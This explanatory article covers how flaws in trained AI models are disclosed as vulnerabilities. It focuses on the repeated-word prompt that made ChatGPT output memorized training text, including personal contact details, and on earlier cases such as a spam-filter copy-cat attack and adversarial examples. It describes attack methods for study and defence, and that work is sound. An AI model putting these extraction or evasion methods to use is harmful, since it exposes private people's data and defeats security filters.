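# Disclosing Flaws in Trained AI Models as Vulnerabilities: Training Data Extraction and Similar Cases

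## Models, applications and the vocabulary of disclosure

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that when a user told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to repeat a word forever, it would sometimes stop repeating the word and output passages from its training data. Some passages contained real people's phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers published the finding in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days after telling OpenAI about it.

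The weakness lay in the trained model itself. Security researchers have long reported mistakes in ordinary software by telling the maker privately, after which the maker corrects the code and a public notice follows. This practice suits language models badly because their behaviour comes from their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and no programmer writes by hand. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), nobody can yet clearly link those numbers to what a model will do. Whoever handles a finding of this kind therefore has to work out exactly what the finder is reporting, what would fix it, and who needs to know.

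### Where a flaw can lie

A company that trains a model usually runs it on its own servers and lets other companies use it through an API (application programming interface), through which programs send text to the model and receive its replies. Filters may inspect the text going in or out and block some of it. The application is the product that customers see, built around the model, API and filters, with its own instructions, documents and databases. A flaw can lie in the model's weights, the API, the filters or the application.

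In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop runs a customer-service bot on a model it rents from an AI company, and the bot gives a shopper a stranger's home address.

Perhaps the shop connected the bot to its order records and forgot to check who was asking. In that case, the flaw is in the application. The shop's programmers can fix it by adding the check, and the AI company's other customers don't need to be told.

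Another possibility is that the AI company's servers mixed up two sessions and sent the shopper part of a reply meant for someone else. This is an ordinary bug in the API. The shop can only report it, but one fix by the AI company protects everyone who uses the service.

A filter may also be at fault. Suppose the shop filters addresses out of the bot's replies, but the filter missed this one because the bot wrote the house number in words. Whoever runs the filter can extend it to catch such cases. But the filter did not put the address in the reply, so when a filter fails in this way, the address always has another source.

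That source may be the weights. In that case, the AI company trained its model on a web page that contained the address, and the model can now reproduce it. The shop cannot fix this by deleting a record or correcting its code. Only the AI company can change the weights, and until it does, the same address can come out of a tutoring app or a search tool that uses the same model. A model-level property is a behaviour or content that comes from the trained weights and so appears in every application built on them. Each application can try to hide it with a filter. If the AI company has released the weights for download, old copies remain in use even after it corrects the model, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* concludes that such a release cannot be taken back.

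All of this looks the same to the shopper, who sees only that a bot gave out an address. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on bug reports, found that 48% of model providers ran a disclosure programme for AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. People who find a flaw may not know where to report it, particularly when a product does not reveal which model it uses. AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to act on a report they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, is available through a website, an API and other firms' products. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that even within one company, the fix may fall to the data engineers, the people who train the model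 or the application developers, who often work in separate teams.

### Vulnerability and exploit

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. The researchers who found the ChatGPT flaw explained the difference with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website builds its commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL containing "drop table users" can end the intended command early and add another that deletes the site's list of users.

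The vulnerability is that the site pastes what visitors type into its database commands, and the fragment containing "drop table" is one exploit. The site's owner could install a firewall that rejects every request containing "drop table", but attackers would then look for another fragment with the same effect. To remove the vulnerability, the programmer has to change how the site builds its commands, so that the database treats anything a visitor types as data and never as instructions.

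In the ChatGPT case, the exploit was the request to repeat a word. The researchers saw two weaknesses behind it: the model had memorized training text, and it was prone to divergence, which means leaving a repetitive task and producing unrelated text. OpenAI could filter out the request or train the model to refuse it, but both weaknesses would remain, and someone could exploit them with a very different prompt.

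The comparison holds less well for repairs. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, and anyone with the code can check that they have done so, but there is no standard repair for a model that has memorized too much. It is also harder to say where the weakness begins, because the ability that lets a model give out a private address also lets it recite a famous poem, which many users want. Partly for these reasons, some researchers, including Longpre and colleagues, prefer the broader term "flaw", which covers any condition that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy.

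### Pre-training, alignment and memorization

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token, using billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story. In the next stage, alignment, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its replies, so that it follows instructions, responds in the manner of an assistant and refuses some requests. A production model is one that a company offers to the public as a product, with its safeguards in place.

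Most of what a model learns in pre-training is general, such as grammar or the usual shape of a legal notice. But it also learns some passages word for word, which is called memorization and happens especially with passages that occur many times in the training data. Nasr and colleagues extracted nearly a gigabyte of training text from GPT-Neo 6B, an openly published model whose weights compress to a few gigabytes, and estimated that verbatim text takes up about a tenth of its capacity.

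Alignment makes memorized text harder to extract. A base model will continue any fragment a user gives it. A chat model receives the fragment inside a conversation and starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn, so the user cannot simply make it continue the fragment. It may also decline to complete the text. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the start of a memorized passage about the BBC, it replied that the information was incomplete.

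Researchers measure memorization in two main ways, and the difference matters for disclosure. Gen(p) is the text that a model generates from a prompt p, and x is a passage in the training data.

- **Extractable memorization:** x is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- **Discoverable memorization:** x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x, where p is the text that comes just before x in the training data.

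A tester who has the training data can test for discoverable memorization by giving the model the start of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest. For example, if a training page reads "Our office is at" and then gives an address, the tester enters those words and checks whether the address follows. The developer can run this test at scale. An outsider has to find a prompt without seeing the page, and then show that the output is training text. Extractable memorization covers what can be recovered this way, so it is closer to what an attacker can obtain. Researchers had treated discoverable memorization as an upper bound on extractable memorization.

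The bound was loose in both directions. Nasr and colleagues compared the measures on some 16,600 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B. The model had discoverably memorized 5,010 of them. The researchers' attack, which used random snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, had extracted only 1,799 of those, along with 618 that the discoverability test missed. The gap was far wider for ChatGPT. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT supplied the missing tokens in 3.5% of cases. A sibling model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to converse supplied them in 75%. A tester who ran only the standard test on ChatGPT would therefore have wrongly concluded that nearly all of the text was absent from its weights.

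Both measures need a rule for what counts as a copy, since any two English texts share short phrases. Nasr and colleagues required a run of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. They chose that length by checking news articles written after the training data was collected, where they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that figure. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but report that models ranked the same at 40 and 100 tokens. The threshold is better for counting copies than for judging harm. A street address is perhaps a dozen tokens long, so a model could output one without it counting as a copy, unless the model also reproduced enough of the surrounding text.

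Later work has loosened the definitions. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce x on some tries and not others. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a measure of how likely x is to appear at least once in n tries. If the chance on a single try is q, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so a passage with a one in a hundred chance on each try has about a 95% chance of appearing within 300 tries. Other measures accept near copies, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) discusses how to set the threshold for them by scoring text from outside the training data. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), exact completion of a training passage is still the most common test, both in research and in developers' own reports on new models.

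### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day norm

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder of a vulnerability tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed or announced period, called the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988. Its *Understanding CVD* describes the roles. A finder discovers the vulnerability, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor that makes or maintains the product. Deployers apply the fix. A coordinator can step in when many parties are involved or the vendor does not respond.

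In the furniture shop's case, the shopper is both finder and reporter. The AI company is the vendor of the model, and the shop, which deploys that model, is the vendor of the bot. A shopper who writes only to the shop may never reach the AI company, the only party able to change the model's weights. Willis (2025), of Google's security team Project Zero, describes a similar problem with conventional products, where suppliers have fixes for chips and their drivers that device makers have not yet adopted.

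The 90-day embargo comes from Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, and Nasr and colleagues cited its policy to explain their own wait. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let vendors decide when to release details for over a decade before the team existed. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. The 90-day deadline gave vendors a reason to fix flaws sooner, because the details would come out with or without a fix. Google (2015) called this a "middle-of-the-road" choice at a time when CERT/CC allowed 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, allowed 120. By July 2025, Project Zero had set the deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 of them without a patch.

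Project Zero's defense of publishing unfixed vulnerabilities is weaker for chatbots. It argues that publication gives attackers little help because its reports usually describe one step in a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. But the repeated-word prompt was a single sentence, and a user who read about it needed no further skill to try it.

An embargo also binds only those who have agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* warns that anyone else may notice the same vulnerability and publish it. In August 2023, other people did post about ChatGPT's odd response to repeated words, though they didn't realize that the output was training text.

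When Nasr and colleagues wrote to OpenAI, Google Project Zero followed its *90+30 policy*. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it did, users had 30 more days to install it before Project Zero published the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report in nearly every case, and it will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. AI tools have made it more likely that several people will find the same bug, and they let attackers work out a bug from its patch almost at once, so secrecy protects users for less time. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave similar reasons for shortening the company's own 90-day window. For vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the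 window will be 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

Shorter deadlines suit software that a vendor can patch in weeks. Fixing a flaw in a model's weights may require retraining the model, so such flaws are closer to the cases for which the organizations that set these deadlines make exceptions. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows later publication when a fix requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Project Zero withheld the details of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, for 216 days.

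Under the new policy, Project Zero will also publish without first settling whether a bug is fixed. Silvanovich writes that the team often went back and forth with vendors over this question, and that it was hardest to settle for code that never leaves the vendor's premises. ChatGPT is such a system, so a researcher outside OpenAI can show that a prompt has stopped working but, without the weights, has no direct way to show that the memorized text is gone.

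## First records of flaws in trained models, 2018 to 2022

Official records of flaws in trained models and demonstrations of training data extraction both predate ChatGPT, but they developed separately. The records concerned attacks meant to make classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, pick the wrong category. Privacy researchers worked on extraction and published their results as academic papers.

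### An antivirus product and a spam filter

CERT/CC published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* as vulnerability note VU#489481 on 1 August 2019. Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Security researchers had studied the network and found that simple changes to known malicious files would make it classify most of them as harmless.

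Cylance handled this much like an ordinary software bug. In a statement on CERT/CC's page *Cylance Affected* (2019), the company said it learned of the flaw on 18 July and had since sent every customer a patch automatically. CERT/CC listed the product as affected only before 21 July. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Cylance changed both the model and the software around it, and removed the file features that attackers could most easily manipulate. The article also criticized Skylight, the firm that publicized the bypass, for going around Cylance.

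In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack on Proofpoint Email Protection at DerbyCon, a security conference. They named their code Proof Pudding. The product filters a company's incoming mail, and it wrote details of its spam scoring into each message's header, the block of technical information that most mail programs hide. The sender would not normally see this header, but if a message went to an address that did not exist, the company's mail server might return it with the header attached.

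In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company identified the leaked number as "mlxlogscore", an interim score from its machine-learning spam engine, MLX. The attack used it as follows:

1. Collect a large set of emails together with the scores that Proofpoint gave them.
2. Train a separate model to predict the score from the email. This is the copy-cat model.
3. Search the copy for wording that earns a good score. The attacker can do this offline, as often as needed, without Proofpoint noticing.
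4. Put that wording into a malicious email and send it to a real target.

The people involved disagree about how well this worked. AVID (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, describes malicious emails that passed the live system undetected. Proofpoint replied that it did not use the interim score directly to block spam. It also said that the vast majority of its customers ran a newer engine as well, which updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient.

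The flaw is listed as *CVE-2019-20634* in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known vulnerabilities run by the nonprofit MITRE. MITRE reserved and published the identifier on 30 March 2020. The attack code had already been public for months, in a repository that Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* (2019) dates to 9 September 2019. The CVE record gives no date on which anyone told Proofpoint about the flaw.

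The record also does not make clear what the flaw affects. MITRE's description covers the product "through 2019-09-08", but the machine-readable fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a". INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, turns the date into a version range that ends on 8 September 2019. Proofpoint said that all versions were affected, but a customer could reasonably conclude from this range that later versions were safe. The date seems to reflect when the researchers published, since it falls one day before their repository appeared.

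The severity score has a similar problem. On CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10, this flaw scored 3.7, which counts as low. That rating assumes a small loss of confidentiality, from the leak of the model's scores, and no loss of integrity, so it leaves out the malicious email that might reach someone's inbox. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a weakness type that doesn't describe the leak or the copied model well.

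Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached a server that would return it. Customers could also stop adding the header. Both measures kept attackers from collecting more scores, but neither changed how the model judged an email. An attacker who already had a copy-cat model could keep it, but it would go out of date because Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. In its severity rating, the company classed the remedy as a temporary fix.

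### A vulnerability in a training method

On 19 March 2020, eleven days before MITRE published the Proofpoint entry, CERT/CC issued a much broader record, vulnerability note VU#425163. It covers neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors.

CERT/CC defined the vulnerability mathematically. Suppose f is a trained network with weights θ, and it gives an input x the label y. An attacker can find another input x′ such that:

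- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some chosen amount ε;
- f(θ, x) = y, but f(θ, x′) = y′, where y′ is a quite different label.

For instance, x might be a recording of someone asking for the weather, and x′ a slightly altered recording that a speech recognition system transcribes as a different request, which the attacker can choose. CERT/CC's other examples include patterned eyeglass frames that make facial recognition misidentify the wearer, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla change lanes. The attacks known at the time took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

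The Proofpoint flaw affected one company's product, but the CERT/CC note describes no particular instance of the problem, so it lists no vendors and CERT/CC notified none. To know whether it was affected, a company would have to find out how the models in its products had learned to classify, and CERT/CC observed that vendors tended not to disclose this. The note's severity score is 0, but only because nobody rated the flaw and every component of the score is blank.

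A Proofpoint customer could stop the leak by changing a setting, but CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution for classifiers trained by gradient descent. It recommended adversarial training, in which the developer adds manipulated inputs to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. This makes attacks considerably harder but does not guarantee they will fail. CERT/CC also recommended placing other defenses around the model, and warned that some proposed remedies, such as preprocessing the data, stop working once the attacker knows about them.

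The two kinds of record can describe the same product. If Cylance trained its network by gradient descent, as is common, its patch may have blocked one way past the antivirus without fixing the general weakness. A note about the product could list the flaw as fixed after three days, but a note about the training method could not.

Three of the note's four authors went on to write *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* with April Galyardt (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers how the existing system for managing vulnerabilities would apply to machine learning. Their slides of the same title (Software Engineering Institute, 2021) discuss what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. The slides define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. By that definition, a flaw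 can be a vulnerability without any faulty code, so a model that gives out private training text could qualify. However, CERT/CC limited VU#425163 to misclassification and expressly excluded other attacks on machine learning.

### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

Researchers at Google and two universities were meanwhile studying whether language models reproduce text from their training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added a single sentence containing a social security number. When they entered the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset, but it had memorized a number that was no use for predicting financial news.

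They called such planted text a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. To measure how well a model has memorized a canary, they compared it with all the other secrets they could have planted in the same place. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the researchers could rank these possible secrets from most to least likely. Exposure is then:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

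In one experiment, the canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model had learned nothing about the canary, its rank would probably be near the middle of the list. A rank of 500 million gives an exposure of 1. A rank of 1,000 gives 19.9, and an attacker who tried the numbers in ranked order would need 1,000 guesses. A rank of 1 gives the maximum, 29.9. The canary ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

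A user might still never see the canary, because the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0 and the canary began with 2. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that followed the most promising partial numbers first. It found a fully memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, rather than the billion needed to try every number.

The researchers also tried to extract real secrets, using the Enron email dataset. During an investigation, a US regulator released these messages between employees of the energy company, and some of the messages include credit card and social security numbers. The researchers trained separate models on the mail of individual employees, tested ten of these numbers and extracted three.

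The researchers also tested Smart Compose, a live Google product that suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries in its training data between 1 and 10,000 times. Even at 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, far too low for their search to succeed. Google could use the result to decide how much the model might learn from any small group of users. This was a safety test during development, so it produced no vulnerability to disclose.

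In their experiments, differential privacy stopped memorization, but standard methods of preventing overtraining did not. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise, so that no single example has much effect on the weights. The best model trained this way had an error about 10% higher than the ordinary model's, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

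### Extracting text from GPT-2

In the canary experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) asked what an outsider could recover without that knowledge. They attacked GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages and released to the public. Anything they extracted would already have been on the public web, which limited the harm. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers could not tailor the attack to it.

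The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, a third of them starting from short snippets of web text, and then had to guess which ones it had memorized. GPT-2's confidence in a passage was a poor guide, because the model was also confident when it counted to 100 or repeated "I love you". The researchers therefore looked for passages that were easy for GPT-2 to predict but hard for another program to predict or compress. One of these programs was zlib, which compresses files. A repeated phrase compresses very well, so it is easy for zlib too. A long random identifier hardly compresses at all, so if GPT-2 predicts one with confidence, the identifier was probably in its training data.

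The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, then chose 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations. One of four authors searched Google for each of the 1,800 passages. The team then sent all of them to GPT-2's creators, who searched the training data. They found memorized text in 604 passages. The best combination, which used web snippets and zlib, produced 67 of these out of its 100 passages.

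Much of the text GPT-2 had memorized was news, software licenses and error logs. But 16 passages contained the contact details of private individuals, and one included a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers told that person before publication and received permission to use the example. Some memorized text came from a single web page, usually one that repeated it many times. GPT-2 also still reproduced text that had since disappeared from its original page.

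According to Nasr and colleagues, the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training set. The true amount was higher, since people had checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 passages. Other researchers measured discoverable memorization instead and found that many models had memorized roughly 1% of their training data, 100,000 times the GPT-2 figure. Nasr and colleagues later traced most of the gap to the difficulty of checking the output and concluded that the attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to show.

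### Why extraction counted as a privacy measurement

Two of the GPT-2 study's authors worked at OpenAI, the company's staff confirmed the results, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had disclosed their findings to the company. They used the word "vulnerability" and compared their publication to responsible disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. Yet they published the work as research, with no CVE identifier, embargo or patch. They also noted that they could not contact everyone who was training a large language model, much as CERT/CC had no list of vendors to notify about gradient descent.

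OpenAI had little to patch, because people had already downloaded GPT-2, the text was public, and the attack had yielded only a few hundred passages. Many researchers also still doubted that large models memorized much. They associated memorization with overfitting, which occurs when a model does much better on its training data than on new text, and GPT-2 showed little sign of overfitting. The study's main contribution was to show that GPT-2 memorized text anyway and that larger versions memorized more. In one test, the largest version reproduced every web address that appeared at least 33 times in a particular document, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

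Carlini and colleagues advised developers of future models to remove duplicate text, use differential privacy and test for memorization before release. They called their work "a cautionary tale" about training on sensitive data. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) considered many machine-learning vulnerabilities fundamentally different from those in ordinary software, and thought it too early to know whether machine-learning vulnerabilities would matter as much.

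Carlini and colleagues also found a sign of the problem in GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2 that OpenAI was offering through an API by 2020. OpenAI had published 1,000 samples of GPT-3's writing, and at least one contained a memorized passage that the model had produced without any attack.

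## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, 2023

GPT-2 was a base model that anyone could download, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant and kept its weights and training data private. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the GPT-2 study, tried to find out how much training text an outsider could extract from ChatGPT. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the version that OpenAI sold through its API.

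### Why the older method failed

The researchers began with the method that had worked on GPT-2. They took random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, gave each one to a model and collected what it wrote next. This worked on base models. When they generated a billion tokens from each of several open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the output was in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from existing text.

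Because ChatGPT replies within a conversation instead of continuing a snippet, the researchers asked it to repeat a snippet and then continue it. One snippet was "glthumb|350", apparently a scrap of formatting code. ChatGPT repeated it and added, "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The researchers collected 50 million tokens this way, and only 0.02% of them were part of a copied sequence. By this measure, ChatGPT leaked less than any other model they had tested, including the much weaker OPT 1.3B.

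ChatGPT had either memorized very little or memorized a great deal that alignment kept from coming out. The first explanation seemed less likely because larger models generally memorize more, and gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well to be a small model. To test this, the researchers gave the same kind of snippets to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, ChatGPT's non-conversational counterpart. At least 0.85% of its output was copied, about 40 times ChatGPT's rate. This suggested that alignment was the reason, though OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained either model.

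### Repeating a word

The researchers then looked for a prompt that would make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot. A typical one told it to repeat a word forever and gave the word "poem" 50 times. The attack went as follows:

1. ChatGPT repeated "poem" several hundred times, as requested.
2. It then diverged and wrote something unrelated.
3. Much of the new text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from the training data.
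4. The researchers ran such prompts many times with different words, discarded the repetitions and searched the rest for memorized text.

The prompt did not need the word "forever". ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200 repeats, and it could diverge when the prompt contained only the repeated token.

In one run with the word "book", ChatGPT began producing what reads like a book review blog. The output included a list of one author's fantasy series that matched existing web text, and a plot summary, presumably invented by the model, whose heroine is torn "between Fowler and a soldier named Fowler". Memorized and invented text can run together, so nobody can tell them apart just by reading.

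Repeating "company" produced memorized text more than 164 times as often as repeating "know". Some words made ChatGPT diverge less often, and some led to less memorized text even when it did diverge. The word also influenced the subject of the text. "Book" and "poem" produced passages from novels and whole poems, including *The Raven*, while obscene words tended to produce explicit material.

The security company Palo Alto Networks tried the attack on a range of AI apps and found that most were not vulnerable, but one still was.

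### Matching the output against the web

To show that ChatGPT's output was training data, the researchers needed something to compare it with. The GPT-2 team had searched Google by hand and then asked OpenAI to check. Nasr and colleagues instead approximated the secret training data by combining four public language-model training datasets: The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. After removing duplicate documents, they had nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web.

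The researchers searched this collection for exact matches under their 50-token rule and excluded trivial ones, such as long stretches of blank space. ChatGPT's training data probably included many of the same web pages.

Reading through nine terabytes for every passage would take far too long, so the researchers used a suffix array, an index that makes any piece of text quick to find. A suffix is whatever remains of a text from a given position to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, with positions counted from 0, they are:

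| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| ana | 3 |
| anana | 1 |
| banana | 0 |
| na | 4 |
| nana | 2 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. It is useful because any string in the text is the beginning of some suffix.

Suppose we want to know whether "nan" occurs in "banana". We start near the middle of the list, with "anana". Since "nan" comes later alphabetically, we can ignore the first three suffixes. The middle one of the remaining three is "na", and "nan" comes after that too. This leaves "nana", which begins with "nan", so "nan" occurs at position 2.

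Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining list, so searching nine trillion entries would take only about 43 comparisons. The researchers' index took up 45 terabytes, too much for one machine's memory, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running all the searches for the study took three weeks on one large cloud computer, and over half of that time was spent moving data to and from disk.

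This method misses any training text that is not in the collection. To see how much it missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 on the web, while the automatic method had found 70. Some of the difference may be because the manual search also accepted passages that matched nearly word for word.

The opposite worry is that a model might produce a match without having memorized anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The researchers used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after it was collected. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it produced the next ones exactly:

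| Length of the match | Passages in the training data | Estimated rate for new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens, but almost none of it at 50 tokens. Even the 0.04% comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

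In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), a co-author of the ChatGPT study, describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum for a valid claim. Even a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt contains the matching text. Cooper gives the example of a prompt that supplies the first line of a Harry Potter book and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot will do so whether or not it has memorized the line. The repeated-word attack avoided this problem because its prompts supplied only a single word.

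Some of the matches are better evidence of memorization than others. ChatGPT produced an alphabetical list of countries, which a capable model might write without having memorized a particular page. But it also produced an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random strings, which it could hardly have produced by chance.

### What the attack recovered

With $200 worth of queries, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, gives the total as 27,171 for the same $200. Under the repeated-word attack, ChatGPT emitted memorized text about 150 times as often as it had when prompted with the Wikipedia snippets, and three times as often as the instruct model had.

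Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The researchers also found computer code, the full abstract of a paper in *Nature* and bibliographic details from hundreds of other papers. Sometimes ChatGPT merged two memorized texts, such as two common software licenses.

The researchers examined 15,000 generations to measure how often the output contained personal information. They used fixed patterns to find phone numbers and addresses, and a language model to catch irregular forms such as "sam AT gmail DOT com". They then searched their collection for each item to check that ChatGPT had not made it up. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the generations. Of the generations that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained at least some that was real.

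The 16.9% figure may include a good deal of harmless material, because the search also covered names, birthdays, web addresses and social media handles. One of the longest memorized passages, for example, gives the dates of Harry Carey, a silent film star. The figure amounts to about 2,500 generations, but the researchers report recovering the personal information of only "dozens of individuals". In the conference version, Nasr and colleagues used a narrower test and found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%. They warn that the software for finding them is imperfect. The attack did expose real contact details, including a complete email signature.

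An attacker could choose the repeated word, but could not use the attack to get a particular person's address or the rest of a particular document. Someone without the nine-terabyte collection would also have to work out which passages came from the training data. The researchers showed that the zlib comparison from the GPT-2 study could help, but even at its best setting, only a little over 30% of the passages it selected turned up in a web search.

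### Estimating the total

The researchers also wanted to know how much an attacker with more money could extract. They compared this to estimating the number of fish in a lake. Suppose you catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later you catch 50 fish, and 10 of them are marked. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 100 fish you marked are probably about a fifth of the population, which gives an estimate of 500. In general, if you mark N fish and then catch K, of which L are marked, the estimate is NK/L.

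This works only if every fish is equally easy to catch. A language model produces some memorized passages far more often than others, so the same ones keep turning up, which makes L too large and the estimate too low.

The researchers therefore used the Good–Turing method, which allows for such differences. It estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of all items so far that have appeared exactly once. Over 93% of the memorized strings from ChatGPT had appeared only once, so most of what it could produce was probably still unseen. By simulating further queries, they estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million different sequences of 50 tokens.

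The researchers called this figure "exceptionally poor". When they applied the method to GPT-Neo 6B, which was far cheaper to query, its results were too low until they had extracted about 500 million examples. They had extracted less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

Their larger estimate came from comparing how quickly each model produced new memorized sequences. ChatGPT produced them faster than any of the open models, with little sign of slowing down. If its output followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B's, it would eventually yield hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Such comparisons can be unreliable. In the same study, Pythia 1.4B, another open model, at first produced more new memorized text than GPT-Neo 6B but later fell well behind. The gigabyte figure is therefore an informed guess, and nobody has extracted close to that much text from ChatGPT with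 this attack.

The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had memorized so much because OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, so a company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer. Good text is limited, so longer training means repeating the same data. Other researchers had trained a set of models with between 1 and 44 passes over their data, and the attack could generally extract a larger share of the data from models trained with more passes. OpenAI has not published the details of gpt-3.5-turbo's training, so nobody outside the company can check this explanation.

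### How alignment hid the memorization

On the standard test for discoverable memorization, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the 1,000 longest extracted passages, compared with 75% for the instruct model. Allowing small differences raises the figures only to about 7.5% and 84%, so strict scoring does not explain the gap.

OpenAI had probably tuned the two models on different data, so the text both had memorized most likely came from pre-training. The later tuning had changed how ChatGPT responded to a prompt without removing much of what it had memorized. This would be expected if tuning is short compared with pre-training, since models tend to lose memorized text slowly.

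An auditor with access to ChatGPT's base model could probably have found the problem with the same test, but OpenAI had not released that model, so only the company could run the test. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had examined gpt-3.5-turbo for privacy problems before launch, as it had described doing for GPT-4, but no publication describes those tests.

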